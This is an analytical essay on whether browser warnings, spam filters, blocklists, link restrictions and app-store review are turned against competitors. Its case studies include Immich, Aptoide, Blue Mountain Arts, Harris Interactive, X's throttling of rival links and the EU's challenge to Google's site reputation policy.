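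The team waited a few days for the warnings to go away, then checked Google's Search Console. Google said some pages were trying to trick visitors into installing software or revealing personal information. The addresses it listed belonged to previews, temporary copies of Immich that the project's system creates so developers can test a proposed change. The warnings had spread from the previews to the whole domain, including the team's internal tools. A server that supplies map images kept working, apparently because Immich calls it in the background and nobody opens it as a page.

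The team had nothing to remove, so it explained that the sites were copies of its own product and did not imitate anyone else's. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, but flagged all of it again after the team created another preview. Rasmussen's best guess was that Google's crawler found the preview's address on GitHub, where the project keeps its code and its system posts the address of each preview, then visited the page and judged it deceptive. The team decided to move its previews to a separate domain, immich.build, so that another flag would do less damage.

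An ordinary Immich login page could look deceptive because each person who runs Immich puts an identical page at a different address, and phishers also copy login pages to other addresses. In the Hacker News discussion of Rasmussen's post, one commenter suggested that Google's system had classified one copy, perhaps the public demonstration site, as the original and the rest as fakes. The commenter also saw a weakness in this theory, because the demonstration page has a large banner that the others lack.

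The thread also discussed whether strangers could have put their own pages into the previews, in which case Google might have been right to flag them. An Immich engineer replied that only the project's maintainers could order a preview, and only for code in the project's own repository. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* attributed the warnings to a misconfigured security certificate, but according to an update to the article, the certificate errors appeared because the team had already abandoned the old addresses.

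The evidence suggests the warning was a mistake. Google accepted the appeal quickly, which would be odd if it were trying to harm a competitor. It's FOSS reports similar trouble at other open-source projects. One is Nextcloud, which competes with Google Drive, but another is YunoHost, which helps people run their own servers. *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing* (Brennan, 2022) describes a block on a small Mastodon server, a social network run mainly for friends, three years after Google shut down its own social network.

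The argument that Google is harming Immich deliberately rests on Google's interest in doing so. The subtitle of Rasmussen's post says Google "actively breaks" Immich, but the post describes a service built "without consideration for open-source or self-hosted software". Some Hacker News commenters suspected that Google has no incentive to fix the problem because it benefits when self-hosting is difficult. They may be right about the incentive, but they offered no evidence that anyone at Google acted on it.

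Even so, the error favors Google Photos over Immich. Google Photos has one login page, on Google's own domain, so a check for copied login pages will never flag it. Immich's login page inevitably has many copies because the product is designed for people to run themselves. If the copied-page theory is right, Google's system puts self-hosted software as a class at a disadvantage, and will keep doing so after every successful appeal until Google changes the check. Google can't simply exempt Immich's login page, though, because phishers could then copy it to steal Immich passwords.

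Chrome also warns people when an address closely resembles that of a well-known site, and Google handles mistakes in these warnings differently from those in Safe Browsing. According to Chromium's *“Lookalike” Warnings in Google Chrome*, developers watch which sites trigger the most warnings and turn off the mistaken ones. They also tell site owners about a new check through a message in the browser's developer console at least one release before users see any warning. Advance notice would be riskier in Safe Browsing, because a phisher could collect passwords in the meantime, but looking for false positives without waiting for complaints would carry less risk.

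### Safari's separate list

Apple's Safari browser checks sites against both Google's list and one of its own, according to developers who have examined the files it stores. In July 2026 the owner of two websites, each a week old, reported on Apple's developer forum that Safari was calling both fraudulent, while Google and every other service the owner tried found them clean. A developer with the same problem replied to the thread, *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari*. That developer had moved a product to a new domain after a warning, and the new domain got a warning almost at once. The developer suspected that Safari had flagged the new domain because the old address automatically redirected to it.

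One of the two developers then found that all four of their sites were hosted by Aeza, a Russian company that the United States sanctioned in 2025 as a "bulletproof" host, one that shelters criminals' websites from complaints. In August another developer posted *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning on a domain that is clean in Google Safe Browsing*, about a site for tracking strength training. The site's previous address had belonged to a block that Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, lists as bulletproof hosting. The developer had moved to another host, but Safari flagged even a new subdomain the first time it loaded.

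If the hosting theory is right, these warnings had a reasonable basis, because criminals cluster at such hosts and a cheap new site there deserves more suspicion than most. The warnings still hit people who may have done nothing wrong. The developers complained about Apple's appeals process, and none accused Apple of protecting a product of its own. One tried three channels and couldn't tell whether Apple had received anything. The owner of a personal domain wrote in *False positive 'Deceptive Website' warning for personal domain* that Google had lifted its flag a day after a review request, while two requests to Apple had gone unanswered.

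The posts come from people with a grievance and can't establish how often Apple gets things wrong, but they illustrate a drawback of separate lists. A mistake on a list that browsers share appears in all of them, but one successful appeal fixes it. When Apple adds its own list, the site owner has to persuade Apple as well.

### Play Protect and the Aptoide store

Android lets people install apps from outside Google's own store, Google Play. Google checks these apps with Play Protect, a scanner that comes with the phone. *Keeping 2 billion Android devices safe with machine learning* (Tetali, 2018) reported that by May 2018 Play Protect was running automatically in the background on more than 2 billion devices. That year it scanned over 50 billion apps a day (Mishra and Watkins, 2019). Play Protect can warn users about an app, disable it or remove it from the phone.

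Aptoide, based in Lisbon, runs an Android app store that competes with Google's. In June 2018, Google's Play Protect began warning Aptoide's users that the store could download harmful apps and telling them to uninstall it. In an EU antitrust complaint that July, Aptoide said the store could no longer install apps for users who ignored the warning. Competition Policy International's *Aptoide files antitrust complaint against Google* summarises Bloomberg's report on the complaint.

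Aptoide also went to court in Portugal, and on 22 October 2018 it announced that it had won an injunction, a court order issued before any full trial. According to Aptoide's *EU National Court Rules Against Google in Anti-Trust Process* (2018), the order applied in 82 countries and required Google to stop Play Protect from removing the store without users' knowledge. Aptoide said it had lost more than 2.2 million users in 60 days because of the removals.

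The press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Reuters attributed the news of the ruling to Aptoide in a story The Star carried as *Aptoide wins court battle against Google in landmark case*. According to Portugal Startups, the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico reported that the court had also ordered Google to withdraw the malware alerts, but that report too relied on Aptoide, through an interview with its chief executive, Paulo Trezentos. None of these accounts gives the court's reasoning. The injunction shows that a judge thought Aptoide's claim strong enough to act on quickly, but it doesn't establish why Google flagged the store.

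### What reason did Google have?

Aptoide said that Google never told it why. In June 2019, eight months after the injunction, the company started a campaign called "Google Play Fair" and complained that Google had not answered its queries, according to Android Police's *Aptoide launches Google Play Fair campaign website as antitrust row escalates* (2019). To show that its apps were safe, Aptoide cited a study by a Japanese university and results from VirusTotal.

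Android Authority's *Alternative app store Aptoide calls for Google to 'play fair'* (2019) reported pirated copies of Minecraft, Monument Valley and Grand Theft Auto: Vice City in the store, but could not tell whether they were the reason for Google's flag. Piracy isn't malware, but a store that lets pirated games through may not be checking carefully for infected ones. Aptoide also lets users create and share their own stores, which makes checking harder.

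Google had general evidence for caution about apps from outside Google Play. Google (2020) said Play Protect prevented 1.9 billion malware installations from such sources in 2019. Google has also claimed that apps from its store are eight times less likely to harm a device than apps from elsewhere, though Android Authority noted that it was unclear which other sources Google meant. Neither figure measures the risk from Aptoide's apps specifically.

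Ganti, in *Aptoide Launches ‘Google, Play Fair!’ Campaign Following Monopolistic Practices*, thought it strange that Google flagged Aptoide but treated Samsung's and Amazon's stores as safe. This is the most useful evidence in the dispute because all three stores compete with Google's. If Google simply wanted to suppress competing stores, Samsung's and Amazon's were obvious targets, so sparing them suggests a reason specific to Aptoide. But Google could also have spared them because Samsung, which makes Android phones, and Amazon, which is very large, were much riskier to provoke than a small Portuguese company.

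An accident seems less likely with Aptoide than with Immich. Google said in 2018 that when its systems identified a new harmful app, security experts confirmed the finding before Play Protect acted. If Google followed that procedure, a person reviewed Aptoide and approved the flag. That person may have found a real danger, and Google's records would presumably show what it was.

Aptoide's later account suggests that the injunction had limited effect. In 2019 the company said phones were still hiding its store, according to The Mobile Indian's *Aptoide app store lashes out at Google for not playing fair*. Ganti wrote that people had to switch off Play Protect to keep using the store, but the two Android Authority reporters installed it without trouble. Aptoide had promised to sue for damages within a week of the injunction. Its history of the dispute, *Fighting the good fight for Digital freedom*,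 mentions no award or further ruling in Portugal.

### The warnings return in a US lawsuit

On 14 April 2026 Aptoide sued Google in federal court in San Francisco. Warnings play a smaller part in this case than in the Portuguese one. According to MLex's *Google faces US monopolization claims from Portuguese app distributor* (2026), Aptoide claims that Google used unlawful agreements to monopolise app distribution and billing on Android. Aptoide alleges that Google locked in phone makers and paid for exclusive deals with developers. It also alleges that Google deliberately created "friction" for people looking for other stores, according to Android Authority's *Another rival is coming for Google over its app store practices* (2026). The newsletter article *Aptoide sues Google over Android distribution monopoly* (2026) reports that Aptoide also accuses Google of using Play Protect to suppress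 competing stores.

Aptoide wants an injunction and triple damages, according to heise's *Aptoide files antitrust lawsuit against Google in the USA*. To win damages for the warnings in particular, it would have to separate the users it lost because of the warnings from those it lost because of the exclusive deals, and the two groups probably overlapped. By August, Aptoide's games store was available inside Google Play in the United States under a court order from another company's case, and the judge in that case had told Google to drop the extra steps and warning screens for rival stores installed through Google Play, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *Google ordered to remove scary warnings when installing third-party app stores*.

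### Warnings about anything unfamiliar

Google warned users about Immich and Aptoide after judging them dangerous, whereas Microsoft's SmartScreen warns about a program simply because it is unfamiliar. The user sees a message that Windows has protected the computer, and has to click "More info" before a button to run the program appears.

Even a new publisher that signs its releases needs enough early customers who are willing to click past the warning. Companies used to be able to avoid this by buying an extended validation certificate, a more expensive kind whose issuer checks that the company legally exists. Microsoft stopped giving those certificates instant reputation in 2024. This closed a route that criminals could also pay for, and left Microsoft's own store as the only way to avoid the warning from the start.

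Samsung's Auto Blocker, a feature on its Galaxy phones, stops people installing apps from anywhere except stores Samsung has authorised, without assessing whether a particular app is harmful. Samsung introduced it as an option in 2023 and turned it on by default in 2024. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and has its own app store, sued Samsung and Google that September. In *Filing Suit Against Google and Samsung for Illegally Colluding to Block Competition*, Epic called the feature part of a long series of deals between the two companies to protect Google's monopoly.

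Samsung replied that the feature protected users' security and privacy and that users could turn it off at any time. Google called the suit meritless and said that phone makers were free to take their own safety measures. A default like this protects people who would otherwise install a fake banking app from a link in a text message. The change of default is harder to defend because Auto Blocker treats Epic's store like that link while allowing Samsung's own store.

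Epic dropped its claims against Samsung in July 2025, saying that Samsung would address its concerns. The companies didn't publish the terms of the settlement, which came before any court had ruled on whether Samsung and Google had colluded.

### How many people turn back?

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how people responded to more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox in the spring of 2013. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates.

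Both browsers have redesigned their warnings since, so the exact percentages are out of date, but a site on Google's list still seems likely to lose most of its visitors while the warning lasts. The warning probably drives away a larger share of new users than of regular users, who have reason to think it is a mistake. This is a particular problem for a small competitor such as Immich, because new users are the ones it most needs.

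In 2011, when SmartScreen's reputation check was new in Internet Explorer 9, Microsoft published figures on its warnings about unfamiliar downloads. Jeb Haber, who managed the programme, wrote that a download that triggered the warning carried a 25% to 70% risk of infection, which means that 30% to 75% of the warnings were about harmless files. He also reported that users who saw the warning deleted or declined to run malware 95% of the time. These figures are old and come from Microsoft itself, but they show how a warning can protect users very well while being wrong about a large share of the programs it flags.

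Aptoide's figures for its own losses are harder to interpret. The company reported losing 2.2 million users in 60 days, and Trezentos estimated in 2019 that Google's actions had reduced its user base by 15% to 20% since June 2018. At the early rate, Aptoide would have lost about 13 million people in a year. That is 6% of the 222 million people who used it in 2018, but close to a fifth of its monthly audience, which was 56 million in May 2019 after the losses. The two claims are therefore consistent only if Trezentos meant monthly users and the flagging continued after the injunction. The press release gives the number of users lost but not the number of phones that showed the notice, so the share of people who obeyed it can't be calculated.

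## Have spam filters been turned against competitors?

Unlike a browser warning, spam filtering usually happens without any notice to the people affected. A filtered message goes to a folder that few people open, and a filtered web page drops in the search results. The sender or site owner may find out only when customers complain or stop coming.

### Greeting cards in the junk folder

Blue Mountain Arts, a greeting card company, sued Microsoft in 1998. The Irish Times' *Hard feelings over greeting cards* reported that 9.1 million people, about 16% of all Internet users, visited the company's site that November, making it the 13th busiest. Visitors chose a card, Blue Mountain e-mailed the recipient a link to it, and the company earned its money by showing advertisements to both.

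Microsoft opened its competing service on its MSN site in the same month. The filter that caught Blue Mountain's cards was a new feature of Outlook Express, the mail program that came with a test version of Internet Explorer 5.0. According to Computerworld New Zealand, Microsoft said that the filter looked for the characteristics of unsolicited advertising and ignored the sender. This is believable, because a card notice was an automatic message in standard wording, sent in huge numbers, with a link to a site full of advertisements, and a crude filter could easily have mistaken it for spam.

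Blue Mountain said Microsoft first called the problem a bug and then delayed fixing it. Microsoft said it had repeatedly offered help and that Blue Mountain responded by suing. Blue Mountain filed the suit on 8 December, during the weeks when a greeting card company does most of its business.

On 21 December, Judge Robert Baines ordered Microsoft to tell Blue Mountain how to get its cards into the inbox, warn users about the filter, and give Blue Mountain 15 days' notice of any change that might affect its cards. Blue Mountain had to keep the technical information confidential, presumably because spammers could have used it too. In a press release, Microsoft (1998) called Blue Mountain's claims groundless and said the order only made Blue Mountain accept help it had already turned down. Jared Schutz, a Blue Mountain vice president, said Microsoft had fought "tooth and nail every step of the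 way".

The warning then disappeared from Microsoft's download pages. Microsoft blamed an engineer who had been working on an unrelated bug. Baines accepted that the company might not have removed it on purpose, but he ordered Microsoft to put the warning on its home page. The Register's *Warning* reported that Microsoft posted the text, but anyone who clicked on it for more information reached a page that praised the new browser and didn't mention the filter.

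In December 1998, Baines helped Blue Mountain adapt its cards to the filter. Late in January 1999, he issued a preliminary injunction. It gave Microsoft 30 days to change the filter so that it no longer put Blue Mountain's cards in a separate folder, according to InternetNews' *Blue Mountain Wins Round Against Microsoft*.

*San Jose Mercury* (Webster, 1999), a post on the news site Linux Today, quoted the newspaper of that name as saying that the judge believed Microsoft had intended to undermine a competitor when it created the filter. That reported view goes well beyond the unexplained December order, and few other disputes over safety gates have produced anything like it. But the newspaper was paraphrasing a remark made before any trial, when a judge has to estimate from partial evidence who will probably win. The post's headline also wrongly said that Blue Mountain had won its suit, when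 it had won only the injunction.

Microsoft removed the filter in March 1999, which solved Blue Mountain's problem but also took the filter away from users who wanted it.

### Does it help that Microsoft junked its own cards?

Microsoft's best argument was that its filter sent notices from MSN's own card service to the same junk folder as Blue Mountain's. It said that Mindcraft, an independent testing laboratory, had confirmed this. A company that rigged a filter against a rival would probably spare its own product.

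However, The Irish Times pointed out that the tests took place after Blue Mountain had sued. Blue Mountain said outside testers had earlier found that the filter let Microsoft's cards through but blocked Blue Mountain's. Computerworld New Zealand reported that Blue Mountain suspected Microsoft had begun blocking its own cards only after the lawsuit. Microsoft could easily have done this. Although the filter ran in copies already on users' computers, the company could reword MSN's notices on its own servers at any time until the filter caught them.

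Both sets of tests could also have been honest. Microsoft said the filter had a "volume control" that let users catch more spam or less, so the threshold varied from one computer to the next. An MSN notice that looked slightly less like spam than a Blue Mountain notice would pass on a lenient setting and fail on a strict one. To settle the matter, someone would have had to run MSN notices sent in November, before anybody had a reason to alter them, alongside Blue Mountain's through the same copy of the filter at every setting.

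If Mindcraft was right and the filter caught every card from both companies, Blue Mountain could still have lost many more cards than MSN. For example, if Blue Mountain sent a million cards a month, MSN's new service sent 20,000, and 1% of recipients had the filter switched on, Blue Mountain would lose 10,000 cards a month and MSN 200. These figures are invented, but Blue Mountain was certainly far larger. A laboratory would report that the filter treated both services identically, which would be correct in the sense that each lost 1% of its cards.

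The same 1% mattered more to Blue Mountain than to Microsoft, though. Greeting cards were Blue Mountain's online business and a sideline for Microsoft. Schutz called reliability the "cornerstone" of such a service, and Blue Mountain had millions of regular users who could lose faith in it, while MSN's service had hardly any. Microsoft also knew what set off its own filter and could redesign MSN's notices whenever it chose, whereas Blue Mountain got that information through a court order. A filter owner in that position can tolerate having its own product caught for a while.

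A test for equal treatment can therefore show that an owner hasn't exempted itself, but not that it cares enough about the errors to fix them. Only 200 of Microsoft's own cards were misfiltered, so it had little reason to fix the errors quickly, even if nobody there meant to harm Blue Mountain.

Some facts favour Microsoft. The filter was off by default, and it moved cards to a folder where users could still find them, although users could also set the program to delete junk after a few days. The Irish Times reckoned that if people had downloaded only 600,000 copies of the test version, the filter had affected well under 1% of Blue Mountain's customers. It also advised some scepticism about Blue Mountain, because the company's lawyer, Gary Reback, was the industry's best-known critic of Microsoft and a win might raise the company's value by tens of millions of dollars. Blue Mountain was more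 worried about the finished program, which it expected to become the most popular browser in the world.

### Blocklists and the competitor who complained

Microsoft wrote its own filter, but many e-mail providers relied on lists kept by outsiders, which gave companies another way to use spam filtering against competitors. In 2000 the best known was the Realtime Blackhole List, kept by the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), a Californian non-profit. It listed mail servers that MAPS held responsible for spam, and Internet providers could use it to refuse mail from those servers. As with Google's list of dangerous websites, a single listing could cut a company off from the customers of many providers at once.

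That July, MAPS listed Harris Interactive, a market research firm that surveyed a panel of 6.6 million people by e-mail. Harris said the listing cut it off from 2.7 million of them. On 31 July it sued MAPS and several providers, including AOL and Microsoft, whose Hotmail service had blocked its mail. Harris sought at least $50 million, according to IT World Canada's *Research firm sues AOL and Microsoft over spam accusation*. It also sued Martin Roth, the president of Incon Research, because Roth had nominated Harris for the list and, Harris said, competed with it.

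MAPS confirmed much of this. Chief Marketer's *Split Decision* reported that Roth had nominated Harris after allegedly receiving spam from it, and that he belonged to a volunteer group that handled spam sent to MAPS's staff and board. MAPS then assigned Roth to investigate his own complaint, which led to the July listing. Kelly Thompson, who managed the list, said that Roth and Harris worked "in the same field" but that she wouldn't necessarily call them direct competitors.

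The other two named complainants were Nick Nicholas, who worked for MAPS at the time, and Gene Sokolov, a systems administrator in Russia whose complaint had briefly put Harris on the list the previous December. Of the three, only Sokolov had no evident tie to MAPS or to market research. But MAPS said it also kept receiving complaints from people who had never signed up for Harris's surveys. In Chief Marketer's *AOL Restores Service to Harris; Harris Loses Round to Get Off RBL*, MAPS's director of online operations, Peter Popovich, said Harris only had to remove those addresses, or stop using the lists they came from, to get off the blocklist.

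Harris replied that it had a record of where and when every panel member had registered. That doesn't refute the complaints, because someone other than the owner could have entered an address. According to InternetNews' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* (2001), Harris generally found its panel members through list brokers and other companies' websites, where visitors typed an e-mail address into a form. MAPS wanted Harris to use confirmed opt-in, which means sending a message to each new address and adding it to the list only if the owner agrees.

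Harris made a separate antitrust claim against AOL, arguing that AOL was helping its own market research subsidiary by blocking Harris's surveys. Harris said AOL had justified the block by pointing to the MAPS listing, but an AOL spokesman said that neither the company nor any of its brands used the list. If so, AOL's own filters had stopped the mail, for reasons AOL didn't give. AOL restored Harris's mail within days and Harris dropped the claim, so no court examined the discrepancy.

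The judge refused to order MAPS to take Harris off the list while the case went on. *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends* (Naraine, 2000) reported that Harris dropped the suit in September 2000, by which time AOL and Hotmail were accepting its mail and it could reach 98.3% of its panel. Hotmail said it had looked into the matter and didn't think accepting Harris's mail weakened its spam defences.

MAPS kept Harris on its list for almost another year, until Harris agreed to use confirmed opt-in. Harris's spokesman then said that people who had confirmed their membership gave more thoughtful answers to its surveys. So the rule was reasonable, and Harris benefited from following it. Roth's complaint may also have been accurate. A competitor is well placed to spot a company's bad habits, and a list that ignored every competitor's complaint would miss some real spammers. MAPS could have accepted the complaint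 and given the investigation to someone else.

Thompson defended the list by telling InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Organization Vows to Fight Lawsuit* that the government had no more business deciding what mail MAPS accepted on its servers than whom it let into its house. This argument is persuasive for a company that refuses mail on its own machines, but weaker for an organisation whose judgement decides what happens on other companies' machines. Those companies had, however, chosen to follow the list and, like Hotmail, could make exceptions.

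Other companies that sued MAPS had mixed results. Yesmail, an e-mail marketing firm, won a temporary restraining order in June 2000 and then settled. InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000) reported that Exactis, which sent bulk e-mail for its clients, won a similar order that November. Media3, a web hosting company, was denied an injunction and later settled. Bulk mailers had a harder time once judges began applying Section 230, the federal law that protects filters. In 2008 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the bulk mailer e360Insight's suit against the Internet provider Comcast under that law. Comcast and e360Insight weren't rivals, so the judge didn't need to consider the exception for anticompetitive blocking that the Enigma case later created.

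### Links to rival social networks

Social networks filter spam partly by restricting links, and a link to a competing network can take readers away for good. In April 2023 the newsletter platform Substack announced a short-post feature that looked a lot like Twitter. Within about two days, Twitter (now X) stopped users from liking, replying to or reposting tweets with Substack links. Some people who clicked on such a link saw a warning that it might be unsafe.

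Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, denied that the company had ever blocked Substack links. He said Substack had been trying to download a huge part of Twitter's database to launch its own version of Twitter, and that Twitter therefore distrusted Substack's Internet address. Twitter lifted the restrictions within days.

Musk's claim that Substack was copying Twitter's data explains the restrictions poorly. If Substack's servers were copying data, Twitter could have refused their requests. Blocking likes on links to Substack and warning readers that a newsletter may be unsafe do nothing to prevent copying. The restrictions also began just after Substack announced a competing product. Together, the poor fit and the timing are stronger evidence of pretext than anything in the Immich or Aptoide disputes. However, Musk may have wanted to punish Substack for the alleged copying as well as to hold back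 a competitor, and no court examined the matter.

In August 2023 The Washington Post found that X was adding a delay of about five seconds to links to certain sites, including Facebook, Instagram, Substack, the small network Bluesky and The New York Times. X sends every click on a link through its own shortening service, so anyone can time the delay. X removed it from some of the sites within hours of the story. The following month The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, found that links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack still took about two and a half seconds on average to pass through the service, more than 60 times as long as links to other sites.

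These timings are better evidence than Mindcraft's because the testers were independent of both sides and could compare the slowed sites with many others that passed through the same service. A delay of a few seconds also does not protect readers from spam or malware, since they still reach the site. However, the New York Times is not a social network, and Musk had criticised it publicly, which suggests that personal hostility played a part alongside competition.

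Meta's deletion of Facebook posts linking to Pixelfed looks more like an accident. Pixelfed is a free, ad-free photo-sharing network run on many independent servers, and its users present it as an alternative to Meta's Instagram. In January 2025, people reported that Facebook was deleting such posts as spam almost immediately. After the technology site 404 Media published the story, Meta said the deletions were a mistake and that it would restore the posts.

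A spam filter could plausibly make this mistake without anyone intending it. Many people were looking for alternatives to Meta's networks that month, after the company relaxed its rules on what users may post, and a sudden burst of posts linking to one little-known site resembles a spam campaign. Meta could have supported its explanation by showing that the filter had also blocked other small sites whose links spread equally fast. Without that comparison, the quick reversal is the best evidence for its explanation, but a company caught deliberately blocking a rival might have done the same.

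### Google's rule against borrowed reputation

Search engines deal with spam mainly by ranking it lower. Google normally assumes that a new page on a website is about as good as the site's other pages. A casino promoter can exploit this by paying a newspaper or a university to host its reviews, which appear far higher in the results than they would on a site of their own. People in the trade call this "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation).

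Google introduced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google calls the practice "site reputation abuse" and punishes it with a manual action, in which a human reviewer pushes the offending section of a site down the search results. Enforcement in Europe began in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026).

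Google defines site reputation abuse as publishing another company's content on a site primarily because of the site's established ranking. Its reviewers therefore have to judge why a publisher ran something, much as Malwarebytes' analysts have to judge whether a program is unwanted. Newspapers have long earned money from sponsored sections and from commissions on sales through product reviews. A newspaper might run a voucher page because its readers like vouchers, because the page ranks well or, most likely, for both reasons. Publishers said Google was punishing ordinary business, and that a manual action could make pages they relied on for income disappear from search results almost overnight.

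ActMeraki, a German media company, complained about Google's anti-spam policy in April 2025, according to The Current, and other European publishers raised similar concerns. The European Commission opened an investigation on 13 November 2025 (Berry, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*, 2025). It acted under the Digital Markets Act, a European law that imposes special duties on the largest platforms. The Commission was examining whether Google treated publishers in a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" way (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). It said its own monitoring showed that Google demoted news sites when they carried material from commercial partners. Google called the investigation misguided and without merit, and said the policy protected users from deceptive results.

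Google competes with newspapers for advertisers' money. A betting company that wants to reach people searching for casinos can pay a newspaper to host its reviews, or it can pay Google for an advertisement above the results. Each time Google demotes a newspaper's sponsored section, Google's advertisements become a little more attractive, so Google has something to gain from a strict policy. None of the press coverage of the case mentions evidence that this influenced Google's reviewers. The Commission didn't need such evidence, because it was asking whether Google treats the businesses that depend on its search engine fairly, a duty Google owes them whether or not they are rivals.

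In May 2026 Google offered to change the policy, and the Commission asked interested parties for comments (Singh, 2026, *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*). On 28 August Google announced that, as a result, manual actions under the policy would stop affecting searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from 30 August (Google, 2026, *Update to the Site Reputation Policy*). Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Site owners can still ask Google to reconsider, and some of them can then take the dispute to mediation. Google did not change the policy outside Europe.

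Google also lifted its earlier penalties for European searches and promised European sites quicker answers and fuller explanations when they appeal. It said a separated section doesn't immediately lose the benefit of the main site, and that its systems don't count the separation itself against a page.

Google has kept its spam policy but dropped the penalty in Europe. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed what he called the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalised publishers, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google said that it remained committed to the policy, and that too broad a reading of the DMA could stop it from dealing with real threats. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that European users were just as frustrated as others by "pay-to-play tactics".

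Publishers may have gained less than Regnier's word suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that a demotion pushes a page below its normal ranking, while separation removes the ranking benefit it got from its host site. A casino section that ranked well only because it belonged to a newspaper could rank about the same either way. Publishers with good voucher pages do gain, because those pages can now compete with other voucher pages without a penalty.

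*Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that Europeans will get worse search results. ITIF says the policy generally spared sponsored content that publishers clearly distinguished from their own, and gives the example of a respected medical site that hosts pages promoting casinos. It also says that the Commission had fined Google a record €890 million earlier in the summer, and that fines for breaching the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Google therefore had good reason to give way even if it thought the policy was lawful, so its retreat shouldn't count as an admission that it had treated publishers unfairly.

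If Google is slow to separate the sections it used to demote, or rarely does so, search quality will suffer as ITIF fears, with more casino pages ranking on their host sites' reputations. If Google separates them promptly and often, parasite SEO will gain little in Europe, and Google will have shown that it could protect users without penalising publishers.

Google has made this unusually easy to check because, as Rijo notes, the same page can now rank well in Berlin and disappear from results in Boston. Researchers could track a sample of pages under manual action and compare their positions inside and outside Europe. They could also ask people in both places whether the results were good, without telling them which rule applied. Local competition and language also affect rankings, so researchers would need similar pages with no manual action for comparison. Google could do this with far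 better data.

The Commission had aimed to finish its investigation by November 2026. In August it said it would monitor how Google applies the new policy, and in comments to Reuters, Regnier did not promise to close the case.

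## Does app store review disadvantage apps that compete with the store's owner?

An iPhone app that Apple rejects has no other way to reach users in most of the world, because iPhones there install apps only from Apple's App Store. By comparison, a newspaper page that Google demotes stays on the web, where determined readers can still find it. Apple also makes many of the apps and features on the iPhone, so its reviewers routinely judge products that compete with Apple's own. Android users can install apps from other stores or directly from websites, but Google reviews everything in the largest Android store and has begun to set conditions for apps outside it.

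### From submission to appeal

Developers send Apple every new app and update for review. Every review has an automated and a human part, according to Apple's *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025). Software looks for malicious patterns, resemblance to other apps and suspicious changes since the last version. A person checks the app against Apple's App Review Guidelines, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law. If Apple rejects the app, the developer can change and resubmit it or appeal to the App Review Board. Decisions about apps can go up through Apple's lawyers to a board of senior leaders, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Those leaders presumably care about Apple's own products too.

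Google's process is similar. Google wrote in its account of 2025 that it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and that its human reviewers use generative AI models to find malicious patterns faster. Google (2026) told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, that reviews take less than a day on average, but that an app in a sensitive category may wait a week or longer.

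A developer who appeals to Google gets a different reviewer, who decides whether the original decision was a mistake and, if it wasn't, whether the penalty was too harsh. British developers who lose the appeal can ask for outside mediation by the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution. The outcome binds neither side, and Google can refuse to take part if it thinks the developer clearly broke the rules. Many developers had told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Google's review was less burdensome than Apple's and that Google explained its rejections better. Google cited this finding in its response to the CMA.

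### What the totals can't show

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. Google rejected 8%, according to Surfshark's *Google and Apple removed millions of apps in 2025* (2026). The gap doesn't mean Apple is three times as strict, partly because Google lets developers run automatic checks before they submit, which catch some faults that would otherwise lead to rejection.

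How often Apple reverses its decisions on appeal depends heavily on who complains and about what. In 2025 developers worldwide appealed against 26,305 removals of published apps, and Apple restored 423 of them, or 1.6%. Apple says it had removed most of these apps for fraud or illegality. In the EU, Apple received 828 complaints about removals or reduced visibility in the first half of 2026 and changed its decision wholly or partly in 268 cases, or 32%, PPC Land reports. A separate EU complaints system for businesses handled only 48 cases in the year to July 2025, and Apple reversed five, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*. None of these three rates is a good estimate of how often Apple makes mistakes. Apple's worldwide report also omits appeals against rejections, although rejected submissions outnumbered removed apps by twelve to one.

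Apple publishes no error rates for its automated tools. It argues that error rates don't apply because people make the final decisions. This argument is less convincing because automated tools often select what those people review. In the EU, automated detection came before 63% of the measures Apple took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

None of these totals separates apps that compete with Apple's from apps that don't. If Apple had wrongly rejected a hundred rival apps in 2025, they would make up about one in 21,000 of its rejections. The breakdown by guideline doesn't help much either. Apple cited its safety section in only 7% of rejections, but a safety argument can rest on other sections. The rule it used in 2026 against apps that build software is in the performance section, along with the rules on crashes and broken links. The totals also leave out Apple features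 built into the operating system, because those don't go through the store.

Outsiders can also misuse the process. PPC Land reports that Apple briefly removed the messaging service Telegram in August 2026 after someone planted illegal content there and reported it anonymously. Telegram is large enough to get such a mistake corrected quickly, but a small developer may not be.

### Parental controls and Screen Time

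Apple added Screen Time to the iPhone in September 2018. It shows people how long they spend on each app and lets parents set limits on a child's phone. Other companies had sold similar apps for years, but Apple gave them no official way to block other iPhone apps. Many therefore used mobile device management (MDM), a technology that Apple built for employers and schools. A parent would install a settings file, called a profile, on the child's phone. The profile enrolled the phone with the app maker's server, which could then send the phone commands, such as to hide games at bedtime.

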